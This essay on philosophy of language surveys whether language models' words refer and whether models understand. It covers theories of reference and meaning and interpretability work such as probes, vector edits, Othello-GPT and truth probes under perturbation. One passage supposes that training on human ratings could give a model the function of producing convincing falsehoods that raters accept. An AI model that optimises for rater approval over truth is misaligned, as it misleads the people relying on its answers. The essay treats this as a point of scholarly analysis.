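Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's mind. In Kripke's account, someone names a thing, other people learn the name from them, and a chain of such borrowings leads to the name's present use. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply this account to AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They explain that an utterance of "Paris" is about Paris because of the name's history.

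Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, show how little a speaker needs to know to refer to someone. In their example, Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads a sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. He repeats this in a text message. The claim is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's, but Luke's use of "Peano" still refers to Peano, even though the only thing of substance he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of the same sentence, the trail would refer to nobody.

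Two examples from Putnam support the point. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if they call an elm a beech, they have said something false, so their word "beech" must still refer to beeches. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about "water", but the word would have referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there.

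Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may be more like Luke than like the ants. The strings in its training text have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories, so they are more than the bare form described in Bender and Koller's second premise. If the model inherits the reference of "Paris" from its training text, its answer "the Loire" is a false statement about Paris. A model that got every question about Paris wrong could still refer to the city, so on this theory no number of adversarial examples would show that its words don't refer.

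The theory requires the model to belong, in some sense, to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen consider the suggestion that members must draw some basic inferences, for example that an elm is a tree. If so, a model that treated Paris as a kind of vegetable might fail to refer to the city, but naming the wrong river wouldn't stop a model from referring to it. They add that language models are better placed to learn connections between words than anything else.

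They reject one argument that models' words don't refer, without claiming to prove that they do. They imagine Izzy, a person isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, whose only contact with the world is a screen that displays and sends text. If Izzy learned to use the screen competently, most people would accept that Izzy's word "Peano" refers to Peano. The case is convincing that isolation alone doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a person, who presumably means something by each message, and critics doubt that a language model does.

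### What the speaker intends

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words used on a particular occasion have meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In one of their cases, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, although the sentence would be true if "bat" meant a baseball bat. So her intention helps determine what the word means here. The same applies to "Paris", which can refer to a city in Texas or a prince of Troy as well as the French capital.

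They extend this to unambiguous words, because any string of letters could mean something else in another possible language, and the speaker's intention determines which language's conventions apply. A speaker intends the animal sense of "bat" if a thought about the animal, and not about the sports equipment, causes them to say the word, even if they don't consciously plan it.

On Kripke's account, a person who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark therefore isn't referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the history of a word can't give meaning to the output of a system that has no intentions.

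On their view, "the Seine" is as meaningless as "the Loire", so strictly speaking neither answer is true or false. They say readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. A critic who accepts this can't say that the model made a false statement about Paris, only that a person who gave both answers would have contradicted themselves.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do use such contradictions as supporting evidence. A person choosing between wordings is choosing between ways of saying the same thing, whereas a language model picks each token partly at random and so can give incompatible answers to the same question. This suggests that its answers don't express a settled belief. But as the Moses illusion shows, people also give answers that conflict with what they know, and nobody concludes that they mean nothing by their words.

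Their other evidence concerns how models work, and some of it is mistaken. They argue that a model can't distinguish the two kinds of bat because it encodes the word as the same vector for both. That is true only of the token's initial embedding. After attention, the vector for "Paris", for example, can differ between a sentence about France and one about Texas. They also argue that a system trained to predict tokens could at most have beliefs about tokens, which comes close to the redescription fallacy.

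A stronger objection of theirs is that people can interpret any set of vectors in endlessly many ways. But people can also interpret the activity of neurons in many ways. Anyone who uses this objection against models has to explain what makes a person's thought be about the city, and then show that models lack it.

Millière and Buckner describe several proposals by other philosophers to weaken or drop the requirement. Koch argues that developers build language models to continue existing patterns of use, and that this fills the role of the intention Kripke required. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to borrow a reference. Lederman and Mahowald hold that the outputs derive their meaning from human texts, somewhat as a copy of a book does.

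Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to the last proposal with another thought experiment. Suppose a community wrote exactly the same texts as ours but meant quite different things by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters and produce the same outputs, so meaning makes no difference to what the model does. This is a fair objection to the claim that models respond to meaning. It is a weaker argument that models' words have no meaning, because people on Earth and Twin Earth also say the same things about "water" while referring to different liquids.

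Models seem able to name new things, such as part of a picture they have drawn with text characters. This is harder for theories of borrowed meaning to explain, because a new name has no earlier use from which to inherit a reference. The problem doesn't affect the "Paris" example, since that name has been used before.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, but both are meaningful. Even for an ordinary object such as a postage stamp, they argue, the examples we have seen don't determine the concept, because a stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online. Roughly, a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered.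 On their view, the meaning of "stamp" comes from its connections with "pay", "letter" and "deliver", which philosophers call its conceptual role.

On this theory, "Paris" means what it does partly because we infer that someone in Paris is in France, that Paris has streets and inhabitants, and that one can cross the Seine there. A model can learn such connections from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. The theory also implies that to tell what a model's words mean, one has to examine how its internal states relate to one another, because knowing its training data and design is not enough.

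The failure counts against the model, but only to a limited extent. If the model connects Paris with the Seine in one wording and with the Loire in another, part of the role of "Paris" is unstable. Piantadosi and Hill treat meaning as a matter of degree and point out that "water" meant something before anyone knew it was H₂O. They don't claim that models' concepts match human ones, and they accept that models need to reason more consistently.

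How much a failure counts depends on which inferences change and how often. Getting the city's river wrong is a minor fault in the role of "Paris". In McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's test, BERT could not tell whether the actor paid the judge or the judge paid the actor. This is a serious fault in the role of "paid", because few inferences matter more to that word than who ends up with the money. Failures caused by typos matter less, since the model may draw the right inferences from a word but not recognise its misspelling.

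On this theory, it is hard to specify which inferences determine a word's meaning. If all of them do, two people who disagree about which river flows through Paris mean different things by "Paris", and it is unclear what they disagree about. Millière and Buckner list this among the view's well-known problems. If only some inferences do, someone has to choose them, and the conclusion about the model depends on that choice.

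Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a different objection that applies even to the word "and". A model might follow the rule that "A and B" is true only when A and B are both true. But an electronic component called an AND gate follows the same pattern, outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1, and its ones and zeros are just voltages. If we read 1 as "false" and 0 as "true", the gate computes "or". So the pattern must connect to something outside itself to mean "and". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that inferential roles need some contact with the world, such as the step from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill can accept part of this, because they treat reference as an optional part of a word's role.

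### When an error requires content

The remaining theory starts from internal states instead of words. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, most philosophers of cognitive science agree on two main ingredients of representation. An internal state must carry information about something because of a causal connection with it, and evolution or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information. For example, some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges. If one fires when no edge is there, it misrepresents the scene. Smoke also carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

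A language model is causally connected to Paris through the people who wrote about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to the way most of us think about enriched uranium, which we know only from what others have told us. Showing that the model has the function of producing true statements is harder. If it is trained only to predict the next token, "the Loire" would be wrong only if the training text continued differently. But when developers train a model on human rankings that favour truthful answers, its success depends partly on facts about the world. The model then acquires the function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents Paris when it answers "the Loire".

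On this account, a high error rate doesn't show that content is missing, because an internal state can only be wrong about Paris if it is about Paris. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, since a false alarm is less harmful than being eaten, but their alarm states still represent predators.

A wrong answer alone doesn't prove that the model has such a state. A toy that answers questions at random may say "yes" when asked whether Paris is on the Loire. We would call that answer wrong, but nothing inside the toy represents a river. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to look for the state inside the network.

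The claim about truthfulness is the weakest step. Human raters reward answers that seem true to them, whether or not they are true, which is the gap Titus pointed to. The model's function might then be to produce answers that raters accept, and a convincing falsehood would fulfil that function. For well-known facts, such as which river runs through Paris, the true answer and the answer raters accept are nearly always the same, so the training history may not determine whether the model's function is to produce true answers or accepted ones.

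The table compares the theories on the Paris example.

| What gives "Paris" its meaning | Does the wrong answer count against meaning? | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A link between the word and what speakers use it to convey (Bender and Koller) | No, and the right answer doesn't count in favour | Whether the model learned from anything besides text |
| A chain of use that goes back to the city (Kripke, Putnam) | No, it is a false statement about Paris | Whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name |
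| The speaker's intention on that occasion (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Slightly, as a sign that no belief lies behind the answers | Whether a state about the city causes the model to produce the word |
| Its connections with other concepts (Piantadosi and Hill) | Yes, to a small degree | How many inferences change with the wording, and how central they are |
| An internal state with the function of carrying information about the city (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | No, if such a state exists | What the state responds to, what it affects and how training shaped it |

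### Meaning without understanding

A language model might produce meaningful sentences without understanding them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave open whether language models understand anything. So even if "the Loire" is a meaningful but false answer, we still have to ask whether the failure shows a lack of understanding.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main kinds of account of understanding. On ability-based accounts, understanding something means being able to do certain things, such as answer questions about it. On model-based accounts, it means having the right internal structure, such as an accurate representation of how the thing's parts depend on one another.

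They illustrate the difference with two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of real measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, because the table includes the effects of air and the formula doesn't. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while someone who looks at how the systems work will prefer EQUATION, because it captures how distance depends on time.

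An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the ability has to extend to new cases. If LOOK-UP's table has entries only for whole seconds, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. EQUATION makes more errors on the original test but does better on the new one, so the number of errors is less informative than where they occur.

The same reasoning applies to the Paris example. If the model answers correctly only when the question's wording is common in its training data, it resembles LOOK-UP. If its errors have little to do with how common the wording is, a lookup table explains them poorly, and something else may be interfering with knowledge the model has.

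On an ability-based account, understanding a question includes being able to answer ordinary rewordings of it, so a model that fails on them has a gap in its understanding. On a model-based account, the failure is only indirect evidence about the model's internal structure. But the model must also use that structure when it answers. Chen and colleagues point out that we would hesitate to say someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they regularly misapply it, even if their brain encoded the law.

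Either account can also require a suitable history, such as a causal connection with the thing understood. Another possible requirement is conscious experience. Some philosophers think, for example, that nobody fully understands grief without having felt it. A robustness test can't show whether a model meets either requirement, so someone who denies understanding on these grounds doesn't need adversarial examples.

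It also matters what the model is supposed to understand. Sahlgren and Carlsson give the example of a person carrying a heavy load who calls out "door!" A listener may be able to use the word in sentences, point to a door, or realise that the person wants help, and can have one of these abilities without the others. The failure about Paris concerns the ability to use words consistently with other words, so it is no evidence about whether a model that also processes images could recognise the city in a photograph.

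## Looking inside to tell misreading from absence of content

If a model outputs that Paris is on the Loire, it may have an internal state that misrepresents the city's river, or it may have no state that represents the river. The answer alone doesn't reveal which. Yetman points out in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that a driver who reaches an unfamiliar destination may have used a map or taken every right turn, and one who fails may have had an accurate map but found a road closed.

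Nobody can open the driver's head to look for the map, but researchers can record and change every number inside an open language model.

### Carrying information and using it

Millière and Buckner give two conditions for calling an internal state a representation of something. The state must reliably carry information about that thing, and the system's later processing must use the information. Carrying information isn't enough, because almost everything carries information about something. A printed map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory, but people use its information about the streets to navigate, so on Yetman's account the map represents the streets and not the ink.

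The amount of information that a state $Y$ carries about a feature $X$ is the reduction in uncertainty about $X$ that comes from knowing $Y$:

$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of average uncertainty. Suppose half the sentences in a sample have a singular subject and half a plural one, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a state lets us tell them apart 90% of the time, with errors equally common for singular and plural, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the state carries 0.53 bits of information.

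To test whether a model's vectors contain some piece of information, such as grammatical number, researchers use a probe. They record the vectors at some layer for many sentences, train a small classifier to label each one "singular" or "plural", and test it on new sentences. A probe that is too powerful may compute the answer itself rather than extract it from the vectors, so researchers prefer simple ones. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but a clever adult's success doesn't show that everyone could.

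A probe can also detect the wrong feature. In a study that Yetman describes, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes of a Llama model separated true statements from false ones with 72% to 97% accuracy. On negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably found a feature that merely correlated with truth in the original statements. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because a different probe might have succeeded.

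To test whether a model uses the information in a vector, researchers change the vector and see whether the model's behaviour changes in a way that fits the supposed content. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing information about number from a model's vectors impaired its ability to match verbs to subjects. If nothing changes after an erasure, the model may not use the information, or it may have a backup. One vector can also encode several features, so a careful experimenter checks that probes for the other features still work after the edit.

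### The test for misrepresentation

Researchers can combine these methods to diagnose an error. Millière and Buckner describe a model that gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the model misrepresented the subject's number, a probe should classify the vector as plural, and shifting the vector towards singular should produce the right verb. The test assumes a theory, such as the function-based one, of what would make the state correct.

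The same procedure can be applied to an adversarial example. In an invented case, a model reads "The judge was paid by the actor" and correctly answers that the actor paid. A typo turns "by" into "bu", and the model now answers that the judge paid. The test would run:

1. Train a probe on clean sentences to identify who paid, and check by intervention that the model's answers depend on what the probe detects.
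2. Apply the probe to the misspelt sentence.
3. If it indicates the judge, change the vector until it indicates the actor, leaving other information in place.
4. Ask the model again who paid.

If the answer is now "the actor", the model probably misread the sentence, meaning that it had a state for recording who paid, but that state contained the wrong person and caused the wrong answer. The edit could also have simply made the word "actor" more likely in any reply. Asking who received the money would help rule this out, since the corrected model should answer "the judge".

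Other results would point elsewhere.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe indicates the judge, and correcting the vector corrects the answer | The model misrepresented who paid |
| The probe indicates the actor, but the answer is still wrong | The content was right, and later processing failed to use it |
| Probes work on clean sentences but find nothing clear in the misspelt one | The typo kept the model from forming the content this time |
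| No probe works even on clean sentences, and no intervention changes the answers to fit a different payer | The model has no content about who paid, and its right answers have another source |

Only the last result supports the claim that content is absent, and it comes mostly from sentences the model gets right. An adversarial example can prompt the search, but studying the error alone cannot show that the model never represents who paid. Failed probes are weak evidence, so the sceptic also needs a rival explanation of the right answers, such as word overlap, that predicts when the model will stop giving them.

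Yetman doubts that success always comes from correct representation and failure from misrepresentation. A map that shows only the highways correctly will still get a driver across Toronto by highway, and an accurate map will mislead someone who holds it upside down. These examples are a good reason not to assume that every wrong answer comes from an incorrect internal state. The test doesn't depend on that assumption, because it can also detect correct content in a model that answers wrongly.

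Some experiments on altered text carry out parts of the test. Han and colleagues used patching to undo most of the flips they tested in Llama-3-8B, but patching copied everything the vectors encoded, so the result doesn't show which content, if any, had been wrong.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives an example of a model that answered wrongly despite having the right content. It tested Minerva-7B, a small language model, on 125 misleading prompts that presented 25 facts in five framings. The model answered 29 prompts wrongly, but in 25 of those cases the true answer was still readable in its intermediate layers. Falsehoods misled the model most often, on 18 of the 25 facts, when the question took them for granted, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" They did not mislead it when the prompt stated them openly and then asked for the truth.

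"Readable" here means that the true answer was among the ten highest-ranked tokens. It ranked first in only five cases. "Paris" might rank highly after any mention of the capital of France through association alone, so a high rank doesn't show that the model had identified London as a mistake. Showing that would require strengthening the true content and checking whether the model then rejected the premise.

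### Board positions, beakers and programs

The best-known evidence that a transformer can form and use internal content comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "A4, E6", without the rules or a picture of the board. According to Yetman, 99.99% of its moves were legal. When the researchers removed a quarter of the tree of possible games from the training data, 99.98% of its moves on ordinary games were still legal, so the model can't have been looking up memorised sequences.

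Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained simple probes that could classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they edited the vectors to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's next moves became legal for the altered board, even though it had read the same list of moves. These results meet both conditions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reports that the board state can also be broken down into vectors for squares, vectors for colours and a matrix that combines them.

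Othello-GPT doesn't always rely on this board. Late in the game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move, it often selects a move before computing the board state. Millière and Buckner also cite work suggesting that the model computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict. So a model can have real content about the board even if it computes that content with shortcuts, some of which might fail in an unusual position.

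In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas looked for similar states in two transformers that read English. The texts described either beakers of coloured liquid, with instructions to pour, drain or mix them, or rooms and objects in a text adventure game. Probes could often recover an object's state after a series of events. When the researchers replaced a beaker's vector with one from a text in which someone had emptied it, the models tended to continue the text as if the beaker were empty.

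Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid, and probes could read the robot's intermediate positions from the model's vectors. To check whether the probes were computing the positions themselves, Jin and Rinard redefined the commands and trained new probes to read the positions that would have resulted. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the information about the original positions was in the model. This control doesn't test whether the model used that information.

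All these settings are small and closed. An Othello square has only three possible states, whereas a sentence about a judge and an actor could describe a vast range of situations.

### Words bound to roles in a sentence

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied content closer to what BERT failed to use in the HANS test. To tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", a model must somehow record which animals are the subject and which are the object.

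Their hypothesis is that networks combine a vector $f_i$ for each word with a vector $r_i$ for its role, and add up the results:

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. The grids are added together, and $W$ and $b$ turn the sum into a vector of the right size. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes a grid whose first column is (2, 1) and whose second is (1, 3). "Dogs chase cats" has the same columns in the opposite order. Adding only the word vectors would give (3, 4) for both sentences.

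To test the hypothesis, McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to a network's vectors, replaced the vectors with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they did this for the variable part of the input at every layer. The six tasks included arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and rewriting sentences, such as into the passive. With the best choice of roles, accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

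They then edited single parts of the sum. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. If the hypothesis is right, GPT-OSS should then respond as it would to "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective worked 98% of the time and moving a relative clause 95.8%, although moving a clause could also require changing a verb from singular to plural. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Edits that followed word order but ignored the sentence's structure mostly failed.

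A model could store "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as unrelated items. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some word-role pairs out of the examples used to fit the formula. The formula still produced working vectors for the missing pairs, doing clearly better than guessing on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. This would hardly be possible if the model had no systematic way of combining words with roles.

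These are the strongest results of this kind for a large language model, because they cover who did what to whom and show that the model uses this information. They don't show that it does so reliably when the text is damaged. The test sentences came from templates, and the researchers avoided every word that GPT-OSS splits into several tokens, although typos tend to cause such splits. The researchers also had to propose the roles in advance.

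McCoy and colleagues accept that the structure is only approximate. In one experiment, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a complex sentence from the vector for its full stop. The decoder got 71% of sentences exactly right from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's cleaned-up versions of them. They take this to mean that the model has the structure but realises it noisily. Such noise is one plausible reason a system that does represent a sentence's structure might still misread it, though the experiment didn't test whether it causes wrong answers.

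They also note that networks often fail on familiar words in new positions. Some networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject made errors when it was an object. A network might form well-structured vectors only for the combinations it was trained on.

### Signals of truth in unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested what perturbations do to internal content. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in ten models, on four datasets. They then altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the words in the style of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), or translating the text into French or Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered set, so a drop in performance couldn't come from applying an old probe to unfamiliar text.

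They scored the probes by how often a randomly chosen true statement ranks above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, all the methods scored at least 0.96 on simple unaltered statements. The scores fell as the wording became less predictable to the model, as measured by perplexity. The drop was about as steep on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

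Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and depends on how closely the input resembles their training text. Their results count against the idea that perturbations spoil only the answer and leave the content intact. The results seem to fit the case in which probes work on clean sentences but find little in misspelt ones.

But a model may lose the signal because it can't identify the statement. Someone may know that Paris is in France and still be unable to say whether a sentence is true because the city's name is illegible. The activation probes also covered only the last token of each statement, so they may have missed information elsewhere, and they didn't test whether the models used the signal.

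Familiarity doesn't quite explain the pattern across models and topics either. The decline was almost absent in Gemma-3-4B and steepest in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, though larger models did slightly better under a method based on their own true-or-false answers. Familiar topics weren't more stable than unfamiliar ones. Translation hardly changed perplexity but damaged the signal more than other edits did, perhaps partly because the translations were done by machine.

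Negating the statements didn't lower the probes' scores, and Haller and colleagues infer that the models' representations are robust to negation. This is one of the more encouraging results, but it is weaker than it looks because negation reversed every label in the set. Even if a model ignored "not" completely, a new probe trained on the negated statements could score just as well by learning to label the originally true statements false and the originally false ones true. A set that mixed negated and ordinary statements would be a better test.

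### Shortcuts alongside content

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that it is a mistake to look for a single mechanism behind everything a model does. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, understanding of the state of the world if it connects concepts into facts, and principled understanding if it finds a rule that unifies many facts. Memorised phrases and crude shortcuts remain in the same network alongside these kinds of understanding.

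Their main example of a concept is a pattern of activity that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to pictures of it, and to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". When the researchers raised the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The pattern therefore carries information and affects behaviour, although such an extreme setting doesn't show how the model uses the pattern in ordinary conversation.

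If Beckmann and Queloz are right, a failure may show only that a shortcut produced the answer on that occasion. It would be a mistake to infer that the model has no better mechanism, or to credit every right answer to the most sophisticated mechanism found in it.

It is less clear whether a shortcut can itself count as a representation. BERT presumably had some internal state that tracked whether two sentences shared their words, and this state drove its answers on HANS. For Yetman, a state that carries information and plays a causal role is a representation only if using that information enables robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions. A rule such as "take every right turn" fails as soon as someone blocks a turn, and the overlap rule fails on HANS, so neither seems to qualify.

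Yetman can keep this requirement without conceding the argument to the sceptic, even though an adversarial example is by definition a small change that the behaviour doesn't survive. The conditions are meant to be sufficient for representation, and may not all be necessary. Robustness also depends on the task and the environment. The overlap rule works well on ordinary NLI datasets, so a state that tracks overlap may help explain BERT's scores there. BERT's failure on HANS matters much more if the question is whether it understands language.

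If BERT represented word overlap, it did so correctly on the HANS pairs it got wrong, because those sentences did share their words. Its score of zero on pairs with swapped subjects and objects therefore may not have come from misreading who did what. Researchers could test this by probing BERT for subject and object on the same pairs, then strengthening whatever the probe detected. If the answers improved, BERT had the right content but the word-overlap shortcut was overriding it. If the answers still followed word overlap, that content played no part in how this version of BERT judged entailment.
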